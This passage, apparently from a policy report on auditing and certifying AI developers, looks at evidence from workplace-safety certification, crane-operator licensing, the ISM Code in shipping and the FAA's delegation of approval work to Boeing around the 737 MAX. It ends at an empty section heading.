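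The supporters are probably right that waiting wouldn't produce a profession by itself. Few evaluators will pay for a demanding credential if no client or law requires it. But the finished AB 1405 includes only part of what the trade groups said was necessary. It provides for investigations and removal and sets rules on independence. It doesn't require a certificate, and the final text dropped an earlier ban on disclosing clients' confidential information.

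SB 813 may supply the missing criteria, at least for auditors who choose to apply. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write them, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first Illinois developers may have to choose their auditors before the criteria are written.

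## Workplace safety: certified companies and certified crane operators

Governments count workplace injuries, which are far more common than serious AI incidents. Researchers have used those counts to test whether companies with a certified safety management system are safer, and supporters of compulsory certificates for crane operators have used them too.

Most of the research on companies concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard that BSI published in 1999 after work by certification bodies from 15 countries, according to Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for a company's procedures. Certified companies are expected to keep improving but don't have to reach a particular injury rate, so a site with many injuries could hold the certificate. The standard's successor, ISO 45001, came out in 2018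 and quickly became the world's third most popular management-system standard, according to Viswanathan and colleagues.

### The American injury records

Viswanathan and colleagues obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies and compared them with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual American workplaces. The certification bodies would benefit from a good result, but they didn't supply the injury data.

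OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total cases by an estimated 20 per cent. It led to a 24 per cent reduction in cases where the employer moved the worker to another job or restricted their duties.

The estimates of 20 and 24 per cent rely on two techniques. In propensity score matching, the researcher uses recorded characteristics (typically industry, size and the like) to estimate how likely each workplace was to seek a certificate, then compares certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were about as likely to seek one. In difference-in-differences, the researcher counts only the certified workplaces' improvement beyond that of the matched group, as in the earlier example of joiners and non-joiners.

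Matching can't account for something nobody recorded, such as a strong union that pushed for both a certificate and safer machinery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a 2017 proposal by two of the three researchers, Johnson and Toffel, to study unions alongside OHSAS 18001.

American injury records are also incomplete. David Michaels, who led the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has cited an official estimate that the Bureau's survey captures only 40 to 70 per cent of workplace injuries. This undercount doesn't affect percentage changes if each workplace misses the same share every year, but it is a serious problem if certification changes what a workplace records.

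Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 60 of them, then records only 48 a year after it is certified, a fall of 20 per cent. If just as many people are getting hurt and managers are hiding more of the injuries, safety has not improved. If staff have become more willing to report injuries and the factory now records 70 per cent of them, the true number has fallen by 31 per cent, to about 69.

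The 24 per cent figure is slightly reassuring, because an injury that stops someone doing their normal job is harder to overlook than a cut finger. But the employer usually decides whether to restrict the worker's duties, so it has some control over that count too.

This is still the best evidence that a management-system certificate predicts safety. It gives buyers a reason to prefer certified suppliers and gives managers a weaker reason to hope that certification will reduce injuries. Smaller studies have been less encouraging.

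### Six companies in Iran

Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran*, compared three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in one province from 1999 to 2009. They found no overall effect. The certified companies' average injury rates, per 100 employees a year, were:

| | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
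| Company 1 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| Company 2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Company 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Company 1's improvement is weaker evidence for the standard than it first appears, because its rate had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the two years before the year it was certified. One of the uncertified companies also improved greatly, from 11.7 in 2000 to 1.0 in 2009, though its rate fluctuated in between.

The other two certified companies were too small to show a clear effect. Company 3 had about seven injuries a year. A 20 per cent reduction would have prevented one or two, and chance alone can easily change the count by more than that.

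We can estimate how much data a before-and-after comparison would need, using the same 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level as in the planted-flaw trial. If N is the number of injuries before certification and 0.8N is the number after it over an equally long period, then:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2²

This gives about 353 injuries before certification. At seven injuries a year, Company 3 would have to collect data for about 50 years before certification and about 50 years after, and even that assumes nothing else about the company changed.

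Pooling the data from all six companies still gave an imprecise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval in Ghahramani and Summala's main model includes both a reduction in injuries of nearly 80 per cent and a more than sixfold increase. The American estimate of 20 per cent is well within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that companies had left some injuries out of their records, perhaps deliberately and especially after certification.

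### A snapshot of Spain

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues used a national survey of 5,147 Spanish organisations, of which 1,898 were certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years and checked answers against outside data where they could.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, but requiring time off | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
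| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, which were more common at certified companies. After allowing for sector and size, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues did find slightly fewer minor accidents at certified companies. But certification, sector and size together explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in minor accidents between companies.

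The figure for deaths is probably weak evidence about the certificate. The averages appear to give every company equal weight, whatever its size. One death in a company of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000 employees, so about ten such deaths among the 1,898 certified companies would account for the whole gap. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so a company that got certified in response to a fatal accident would appear in the data as a certified company with a death.

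Certificates were also more common in dangerous industries. About 45 per cent of the construction companies had one, compared with 29 per cent of organisations in public administration and education. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues call this a negative selection effect. It can be consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces sought certificates, because that finding came from comparing similar workplaces. Companies in dangerous industries may be under more pressure to certify, and the safer companies within each industry may be the ones that do.

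This can distort a simple comparison. In an invented example, certified companies have 20 per cent fewer injuries than uncertified ones in each of two industries.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8 | 10 |
| Offices | 1.6 | 2 |

If 80 per cent of the certified workers are in construction but only 20 per cent of the uncertified ones are, the overall rates are 6.7 for certified companies and 3.6 for uncertified ones. Someone who looked only at these totals would conclude that certified companies are more dangerous. The imbalance in Spain was much smaller. Within construction, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified ones, but the certified companies were also larger, and larger companies tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee.

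### What earlier reviews could establish

Other studies of OHSAS 18001 have also had mixed results. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 149 firms and a Croatian study of 37 that found reductions in accidents at certified companies, and a Colombian study of four that found no reduction. Lo and colleagues found that certification was associated with better safety performance among American manufacturers.

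Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) reviewed research on safety management systems in general in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*. They searched eight databases, found 23 relevant articles, and judged 13 sound enough to use. The results were mostly positive and none were negative, but Robson and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against these systems.

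That caution is reasonable given the 13 studies. According to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research centre that assessed the review, some covered a single workplace. Only one was a randomised trial, and it was also the only study that Robson and colleagues rated as high quality. That trial measured whether workplaces put the system into practice, but didn't report injuries. The review therefore contained no high-quality evidence on whether safety management systems prevent injuries.

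The lack of negative results is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers may not publish studies that find nothing. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination noted that the reviewers had not tried to reduce this bias. But *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), the Institute for Work & Health's plain-language summary of the review, rightly warns readers against concluding that the systems don't work.

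Reviewers still struggle to find good studies. RAND Europe searched for reviews of all kinds of workplace safety measures for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025). It found 2,147 reviews, of which 53 met its criteria. The foundation describes the existing reviews as limited and uneven in quality.

### Certified procedures that nobody follows

Decoupling happens when a company has certified procedures but doesn't follow them. For example, a factory may require workers to cut the power before clearing a jammed machine. If that takes ten minutes and the supervisor wants the line running, the workers may clear the jam with the power on. If they then sign a form saying they cut it, an auditor who reads only the forms will find nothing wrong.

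Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think decoupling may explain the weak results in Spain. They suggest that companies under pressure over their accidents may want a certificate mainly for image, and cite a study of 136 businesses in five European countries in which image was among the top reasons for adopting a certified safety system. But the Spanish survey didn't measure whether companies followed their own procedures, so decoupling is only one possible explanation.

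Studies of other standards also emphasise how much the benefits depend on the way a company implements them. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite many such studies, including work by Aravind and Christmann on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

To measure decoupling, researchers have to look at what people do as well as at the certificate. Tompa, Robson and colleagues (2016) did part of this in *Managing safety and operations*. They surveyed organisations about their management practices and compared the answers with administrative records of injuries and illnesses, but they didn't study certificates. Organisations that managed safety and operations jointly had better results in both than organisations that didn't. A survey can't rule out that well-run organisations do everything better, but it gives more information about daily work than a list of certificate holders does.

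Decoupling also affects how to interpret the American average. If half of the certified workplaces follow their procedures and cut injuries by 40 per cent, while the other half file the paperwork and change nothing, the average reduction is about 20 per cent. A buyer would then do better to find out which half a supplier belongs to, perhaps by visiting during a busy night shift, than to rely on the certificate.

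### Crane operators in Ontario and California

Individual crane operators usually earn certification by passing a written and a practical examination. The National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations* reports two figures that supporters of compulsory certification cited.

Crane deaths in Ontario fell by nearly 81 per cent after the province made training and licensing compulsory, according to a study covering 1969 to 2002. The province standardised both from 1979 and required them of all new operators by 1982. In California, crane deaths fell by 80 per cent and injuries by 57 per cent in the three years after certification became compulsory.

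Neither figure has a comparison group, so we can't tell what would have happened without the new rule. Over 34 years, Ontario's builders could have bought safer cranes, used them differently or had less work for them. The province also introduced training and licensing together, so even a perfect comparison with another province couldn't separate the effect of the examination from that of the training.

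Over California's three years, gradual changes had less time to affect the result, but luck could affect it more, especially if the state, like many companies, acted after an unusually bad run. The National Safety Council gives the percentages but not the number of deaths. If deaths had fallen from only five before the rule to one after it, also a fall of 80 per cent, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in nine.

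### The federal rule

OSHA issued a national rule in 2010. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases final rule on cranes and derricks*, the agency estimated that crane incidents in construction killed about 89 people a year and that the rule would prevent 22 of those deaths. Besides certification, the rule covered topics such as power lines and tower crane part inspections. According to the National Safety Council, the Ontario study had become a foundation of the supporters' case for the rule.

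The National Safety Council later examined crane deaths in construction. Its count is much lower than OSHA's, presumably because it used a different definition. Deaths averaged 36 a year from 1997 to 2010 and 17.4 a year afterwards. This fall of 51 per cent, or about 19 deaths a year, looks close to what OSHA had promised. The difference was highly significant in a simple before-and-after test.

But deaths had already been falling by about 4 per cent a year. If that trend had continued, the average would have dropped from 36 to about 20 without any new rule. When the National Safety Council allowed for the trend, it found no significant change in 2010, when the rule was introduced, or in 2018, when certification became compulsory.

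This does not show that certification had no effect. A national certificate had existed since 1996, and many operators got one because a state, a client or an insurer required it, so some of the benefit could be part of the earlier trend. There are also only four usable years of data from the compulsory period after 2018, because the government withheld the figures for 2019 and 2022. A better test would be to compare changes in crane deaths in states that required certification early with changes in states that waited.

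The National Safety Council deserves some credit for publishing a result that didn't favour certification, since it produced the report with the NCCCO Foundation, which is linked to the leading American certifier of crane operators. In the report's survey, 91 per cent of 376 respondents said that certified colleagues made a site safer, but this finding is less useful because the invitation went mainly to people who held the certifier's own credentials.

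### What the crane examination leaves out

The 2010 rule would have let the certificate replace employers' older legal duty to make sure each operator was competent. A committee that included crane users, manufacturers, unions and insurers had judged that duty ineffective by itself and thought independent testing would work better.

Many people in the industry then objected to dropping the employer's duty. OSHA (2014) postponed compulsory certification by three years after several organisations said that a certificate was not enough to show that an operator could work safely. It later added another year. *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (OSHA, 2018) reports that every company representative OSHA interviewed said they wouldn't let someone operate a crane solely because that person had a certificate, and some compared the certificate to a learner's permit.

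The operators' own union attributed this to the practical examination, which covered basic tasks such as raising and lowering a load and guiding it through a course. It didn't test whether someone could work near power lines, judge the wind, lift from a barge or move a load they couldn't see. No test site could reproduce every situation that arises in construction.

Operators surveyed by the National Safety Council reported a similar pattern. After certification, 74 per cent felt more confident about identifying hazards and 73 per cent about reading load charts, which show how much a crane can safely lift in a given position. The shares were lower for handling loads (61 per cent) and coordinating with the rest of the crew (63 per cent).

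That coordination matters because operators made up only 29 per cent of the people killed in crane accidents between 2015 and 2024. Others were working nearby, including riggers, who attach the load, and signallers, who direct the operator. Federal rules don't require either group to hold a certificate. A better operator can still protect them, but investigators often also find failures of planning, supervision and communication, which are the employer's responsibility.

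An engineering firm's analysis of crane accidents, quoted by OSHA, found strong evidence for training operators on the specific model they would use. But setting up a separate exam for each existing model would take decades, and manufacturers bring out new ones every year. The firm recommended that certifiers test general principles and employers assess model-specific skills. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with new AI models, which are released much more often than new cranes.

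OSHA requires crane operators to be both certified or licensed and assessed by their employer. Since 2018, operators have needed a certificate or licence, which they can take from job to job. Each new employer must also assess them on the equipment they will use before letting them work unsupervised, and keep a record of the assessment. OSHA estimated that the assessments, records and extra training would cost about $1.6 million a year for some 117,000 operators. That is only about $14 per operator a year, because most employers were already doing this.

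## Merchant shipping: licensed officers and certified companies

In 1850, the British Parliament made examinations compulsory for the masters and mates of foreign-going merchant ships. Shipping companies didn't need a certificate for how they managed safety until 1998, and that requirement was mainly a response to a ferry disaster in 1987.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193.

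Mr Justice Sheen led the official inquiry. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was near the doors but didn't think closing them was part of his duties. The chief officer had to make sure they were closed, but he left for the bridge before anyone had done so. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge. Nobody reported a problem to him, and the company's standing orders allowed him to assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone told him otherwise.

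The captain and chief officer both held certificates of competency and knew that a ferry shouldn't sail with its doors open, so a harder examination would have made little difference.

Sheen also found serious faults ashore. The company's orders required the chief officer to be on the bridge at about the time he should have been watching the doors close. In 1983 a sister ship had sailed with its doors open because its assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Captains later asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers dismissed the idea with sarcasm. The company fitted such lights to its similar ships within days of the disaster. Sheen called these management failures "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase quoted in *Safety management and safety culture* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping.

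The inquiry suspended the captain's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. It could not take similar action against the company, which had no safety management certificate.

IMO's member governments called for guidelines on the management of passenger ferries later in 1987. They adopted broader guidelines in 1989, revised them two years later and turned them into the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. According to IMO's *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, the Code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers on 1 July 1998. Most other cargo ships followed in 2002. Britain had already passed a new Merchant Shipping Act and eight sets of regulations by April 1990 in response to Sheen's recommendations, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard (1990).

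### Three certificates

Officers' certificates come under a separate treaty, the 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW). It sets minimum standards, and each government examines officers and issues the certificates. A ship today therefore needs three kinds of certificate.

| Certificate | Holder | What it attests |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of competency | Captain or officer | The person has the training, experience and knowledge for a given rank |
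| Document of Compliance | Company | Its safety management system meets the ISM Code for the types of ship it runs |
| Safety Management Certificate | Ship | The company and crew run this ship according to that system |

All three normally last five years. Auditors check the company every year and the ship at least once between renewals. The country where the ship is registered, called the flag state, is responsible for both ISM certificates, but most flag states delegate the audits to recognised organisations. These are mainly classification societies, private bodies that also inspect ships' hulls and machinery.

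The ISM Code builds on personal certification by requiring companies to crew their ships with qualified, certificated and medically fit seafarers. Each company must also name a designated person ashore with "direct access to the highest level of management", according to *International Safety Management*, a summary by the world ports association, IAPH. In 1987 such a person could have bypassed the managers who mocked the captains' request for warning lights and taken it to the directors, who might still have refused.

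A shipowner can hand responsibility for running a ship to a separate management firm, which then holds the Document of Compliance, though the owner may still control the money. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), which a panel of four experts wrote for the agency, recommends considering a duty on owners in such cases to provide enough resources for safe operation. The panel also wants the Code to let captains report breaches directly to the flag state or to the authorities in port.

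### Accidents before and after the Code

Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, compared accidents before and after the Code was introduced. A companion study, *Human Element and Accidents in Greek Shipping*, found 12.2 per cent fewer human-caused accidents after the Code among Greek-flagged ships from 1993 onwards. About three-quarters of the accidents caused by people on board involved errors or violations by the captain, the most highly certificated person on the ship.

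A third study, *An application of data mining tools for the study of shipping safety*, covered every accident to a Greek-flagged ship in restricted waters from 1995 to 2006. It used a classification tree, which repeatedly splits accidents into groups by whichever characteristic best separates human from other causes. Human error was still the leading cause after the Code was introduced, but the analysis suggested that the Code had helped to control it.

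A fall of 12.2 per cent is hard to tell from chance. If it refers to the number of accidents, a reliable test would need about 990 human-caused accidents before the Code and an equally long period after it, according to the formula applied earlier to injuries at the Iranian manufacturers. One country's fleet probably doesn't have that many accidents.

A worse problem is that the ISM Code overlapped with another reform. IMO's members had overhauled the STCW Convention in 1995, and governments phased in the new training standards between 1997 and 2002. The ISM Code took effect between 1998 and 2002. If Greek crews made fewer mistakes afterwards, the reason could be better-examined officers, better-run companies, or both.

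The Code's two-stage introduction offers a way to separate its effect from that of the new STCW standards for officers. From mid-1998 to mid-2002, tankers and bulk carriers had to comply with the Code but most general cargo ships didn't, while officers on all these ships were moving to the new standards. A researcher could check whether accidents fell faster on the ships that came under the Code first. Some companies will have adopted the Code early across their whole fleet, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

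According to IMO's panel, annual losses worldwide fell from about 200 ships three decades ago to 26 in 2023, but satellite navigation, better ships and stricter port inspections arrived over the same period. Reported serious casualties, which include fires, collisions and engine failures, rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023, but the world fleet also grew, so the risk to each ship may not have risen. The panel noted that most earlier studies had reached no firm conclusion about the Code's specific benefits.

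### What auditors and port inspectors find

The panel also read 65 accident investigations from 2010 onwards and found that the safety management system had contributed to 53 of the accidents. Nearly all of the reports came from a search for ones that mentioned safety management, so this proportion can't be applied to accidents in general. The reports are more useful for showing how certified systems fail. In 26 cases people didn't follow written procedures, in 22 nobody had properly assessed the risk, and in 11 there was no written procedure. The panel gives the example of a ship whose manual requires a lookout on the bridge at all times, while everyone up to the company's management accepts that there isn't one.

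The analysts thought that an inspection before the accident could have found the fault in 37 of the 65 cases, and perhaps in another 13. This is a discouraging result for a regime built on regular audits, although the analysts were judging with hindsight and the panel acknowledges that others might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

Auditors also differ greatly in how often they find anything wrong. Between 2019 and 2023, one recognised organisation reported failures to meet the Code in about 9 per cent of its audits, and another in 45 to 50 per cent. Most of the others fell between 20 and 30 per cent. The first may have had safer clients, or its auditors may have been more lenient. The panel mostly couldn't check this by matching each ship's audits to its later accidents and port inspections, because the data it received generally left out the ships' identification numbers.

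Inspectors in any port can board and detain a foreign ship even if its certificates are in order, a check that certified AI developers don't face. In the Asia-Pacific region, inspections that found ISM-related faults fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023. The share of ships with such faults that inspectors detained rose from 24.8 to 37.6 per cent, so the number of these detentions fell less sharply, from about 580 to about 450. Safety management may have improved, but inspectors may also have stopped recording some of the smaller faults.

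Oil companies can't use compulsory certificates to tell tankers apart. They introduced their own scheme, Tanker Management and Self-Assessment, partly because they lacked confidence in ISM certification. Voluntary certificates may still be useful to them. In a sample of 163 Greek shipping companies cited by the panel, those that also held an ISO 9001 quality certificate did better on measures of how well the Code was working, though that could be a selection effect.

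### Life under the manual

Bhattacharya (2012), in *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, argued that neither accident figures nor people's opinions were reliable enough to show whether the Code worked. He instead studied two tanker companies, interviewing crews and managers ashore, to find out whether shipping had the working conditions that self-regulation depends on.

Managers said that their systems were robust and well suited to keeping ships safe, but seafarers said that their own skill and experience kept them safe, and that the procedures were generic and not written for their ship. Managers gave crews little part in running the system. Bhattacharya traced this to poor employment conditions and a lack of trust between the two groups. Seafarers who aren't sure of getting another contract have an obvious reason not to report their own near misses.

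Two companies can't represent an industry, but other fieldwork has had similar findings. Vandeskog, whose work IMO's panel summarises, did fieldwork on eight ships over two and a half years and found that most of the seafarers had a negative view of their safety management system, with many calling it an imposition. The panel also cites research on widespread falsification of work and rest records. A company that understaffs its ships may receive perfect timesheets from an exhausted crew, the kind of decoupling that researchers suspect in certified factories.

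Some seafarers are more positive. Those in *Analysis of the implementation of the International Safety Management Code* described more open communication between officers and crew, and teamwork in place of autocratic command. Finnish seafarers and companies praised better cooperation between ship and shore but complained about the bureaucracy. Most groups the panel interviewed thought the Code had raised safety standards, although most interviewees worked on implementing it and may have been inclined to favour it.

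### How much an officer's certificate proves

An STCW certificate is only as reliable as the authority that issues it. In 2001 David Cockroft, the head of the International Transport Workers' Federation, obtained a first officer's certificate from Panama to expose how easily someone could buy one. He had no training as a seafarer. A port inspector looking for forgeries might not have caught him, because the real authority had issued the certificate.

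Genuine training also varies between countries, and shipowners have complained of a gap between what officers learn and what they need on board. An analysis of 95 accident investigations, cited by IMO's panel, found that companies had failed to make sure seafarers were properly qualified, trained and familiar with their tasks. It also identified poor teamwork and poor communication between the bridge and the engine control room as causes. An officer can pass every examination for his rank without knowing the ship he has just joined, so his employer has to check that separately, as employers of crane operators do in the United States.

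There is less evidence on whether STCW certificates reduce accidents than on whether the ISM Code does. Every officer on a ship covered by the STCW convention needs a certificate, so there is no obvious group of uncertified officers to compare with.

### El Faro

The American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015, after sailing close to the centre of Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people on board died. The captain and officers had the licences they needed, the ship had a valid Safety Management Certificate, and its operator, TOTE, had a valid Document of Compliance.

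The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, recovered a recording of conversations on the bridge. Its 2017 report put the captain's decisions first among the causes. He did too little to avoid the hurricane, didn't use the most current weather information and waited too long to assemble the crew. During the night, two of his officers phoned him to suggest a safer course, but he kept to his own. Seawater entered through an open hatch, the ship tilted, and the engine lost oil pressure and stopped.

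The board also blamed TOTE's oversight and its safety management system, which didn't give the crew adequate procedures for heavy weather, keeping the ship watertight or handling an emergency in a storm. The company hadn't made sure the ship had a working wind gauge, and it left gaps in its officers' training for severe weather. Nobody ashore was tracking the ship's position against the storm. The captain reached the designated person by satellite phone shortly after seven in the morning, and the ship sank within the hour.

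A better system might have given the officers firmer grounds to object, such as a rule that the captain must consult someone ashore before sailing within a set distance of a hurricane. An auditor could have noticed that no such rule existed. The captain's refusal to change course is much harder to catch in an audit, since he might have behaved differently with an auditor on the bridge. The US Coast Guard's own inquiry also criticised the Coast Guard's supervision of the classification societies that inspect American ships on its behalf.

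## Aviation: licensed people, safety management systems and delegated approval

Before an American airliner carries passengers, the FAA has licensed its pilots, certified the airline and approved the aircraft's design and the manufacturer's production. In shipping, flag states delegate many of their audits to outside classification societies. The FAA goes further and delegates much of its work on new designs to the manufacturer's own employees, so an engineer can work for Boeing and also represent the government.

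### From appointed engineers to company units

Congress first allowed this sort of delegation in the 1920s. For decades the FAA relied on engineers it appointed individually. Many were employees of manufacturers, but the FAA judged their qualifications, decided what each could approve and could end their appointments.

A 2005 rule expanded a different arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report from February 2024, a company with proven competence, integrity and expertise applies to the FAA for authority to run a unit whose members make findings and issue certificates for the agency. The company must give them enough authority and protect them from interference.

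Boeing received its first authorisations in 2009, and its unit grew to over 1,000 people, who inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. While doing this work, members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but they are otherwise ordinary employees whose pay and prospects depend on the company.

Regulators have good reasons to delegate. The people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it, and a regulator that checked everything itself would need to hire many of them. Supervising one company's procedures is also easier than supervising hundreds of separate appointees. But Boeing chose the members of its unit, so the FAA gave up much of its say over individuals and, in effect, judged the organisation instead.

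### The 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was giving false readings.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the MCAS software to a commercial decision. Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it fitted larger engines to the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Certifying the aircraft as a variant of the 737 would also spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. MCAS was meant to compensate for the new engines' effect on the aircraft's handling. It began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed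 as acceptable.

Members of Boeing's unit did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to be overseeing. Congressional investigators found several cases in which the unit's members didn't pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. One member raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would need four. Boeing didn't share that result with the FAA or its customers, and had no duty to do so.

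Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that investigators found FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". A harder examination for engineers would have done little to prevent this, because people at both organisations had recognised problems and others had the authority to disregard them.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority.

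An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes hindered* (2021). Limitations in that process still left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing and the FAA had followed procedures could therefore have passed them. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

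### The FAA takes back a veto

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of 2020. Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft has needed the FAA's approval for each person it newly selects for its unit. The company still picks the candidates, but the approval requirement restores part of the older system of individual appointments.

This deals with the risk that a company will fill its unit with unqualified or compliant people. It does less to protect a well-qualified member from a manager who is annoyed with her. The law also required an expert review of the manufacturers' units, and the review panel spent much of its time on this second problem. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews.

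Boeing had already separated the unit's administration from its design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom members could consult. The FAA panel agreed that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Some members reported that their managers had begun treating them differently or that they had been moved to other work without requesting it.

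The new structure was also only partly in place. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old arrangement. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also helped assess her work for the FAA every year. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether the changes were working, Boeing didn't provide any.

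FAA staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers agreed to overrule both the unit's member and the FAA team supervising the unit, without consulting either. If a member refuses to approve a wiring design and the FAA's engineers agree with her, but a Boeing executive can get her refusal overturned by phoning a senior official, it makes little difference who approved her appointment.

Interviews can't establish how often any of this happened. They may understate it, because some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also found that experienced members were leaving Boeing's unit without being replaced, and that the FAA was having similar trouble keeping the people who oversee the unit.

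The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA says that it and Boeing are addressing them comprehensively and that it is tracking each one to completion.

### The safety management system the FAA had accepted

The same panel examined Boeing's safety management system, which had taken a long time to introduce. In 2009 the FAA asked companies whether it should require such systems in design and manufacturing. Boeing replied that it supported the idea but preferred voluntary adoption. It expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be "small" because, it said, it already had effective processes.

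In 2015 the FAA required airlines, but not manufacturers, to have safety management systems. Boeing pledged that year, as part of a settlement with the agency, to introduce one throughout its activities. It was still developing the system when the two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and afterwards it announced that it would extend the work across the company. In 2020 the FAA formally accepted the system at Boeing's airliner division as meeting the intent of the airline rules, an industry standard for manufacturers and the international requirements.

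That acceptance is about the closest thing in this history to a management-system certificate. A little over three years later, the FAA panel agreed that the written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks, but it found that many employees didn't know what the system was for or how it worked. Boeing had concentrated on risk management, one of the four parts of a safety management system, and to some extent on policy, but had not fully put the system into practice.

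Boeing revised its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023 and explained the changes only as "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many employees completed their safety management training but didn't measure whether they had become competent. It also kept its older safety processes running alongside the new system, and employees struggled to tell the two apart.

Reporting problems at Boeing was harder than it should have been. Employees had to choose between several channels. Boeing had set up an internal reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone then recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager might also have to investigate a report from within his own chain of command, so the person investigating a concern might later set the salary of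 the employee who raised it.

The system also covered product decisions much better than business decisions. Boeing had detailed procedures for judging the safety of a design change, but none for identifying which business decisions might affect safety. Boeing's history is a reason to want them. Its human-factors specialists had once set the standard for cockpit design, but the panel found that they had lost influence because of earlier decisions to reorganise the company, disperse and cut staff, and move the headquarters.

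The panel also found that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of Boeing executives' 2022 annual bonus, although the company may have changed the formula since.

Boeing described its reforms in its first annual safety report as "a journey of continuous improvement", and there was some evidence for this. The training became more practical each year, and the panel praised a programme in which employees taught safety management to their colleagues. The panel's brief excluded individual accidents, so it couldn't say whether a better system would have prevented one. But anyone who had relied on the FAA's acceptance of Boeing's safety management system in 2020 would have expected more employees to know what it was.

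In 2024 the FAA extended the compulsory rules to companies that hold approvals both to design an aircraft and to build it, and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. Its earlier proposal called for a code of ethics stating that safety was the organisation's "highest priority". In August 2023, Boeing changed its own policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The panel acknowledged that it may be difficult to regulate how a company puts such a phrase into practice. It was also concerned about the FAA's ability to oversee the expanded rules, and recommended training FAA engineers and inspectors to do so.

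### What studies of these systems measured

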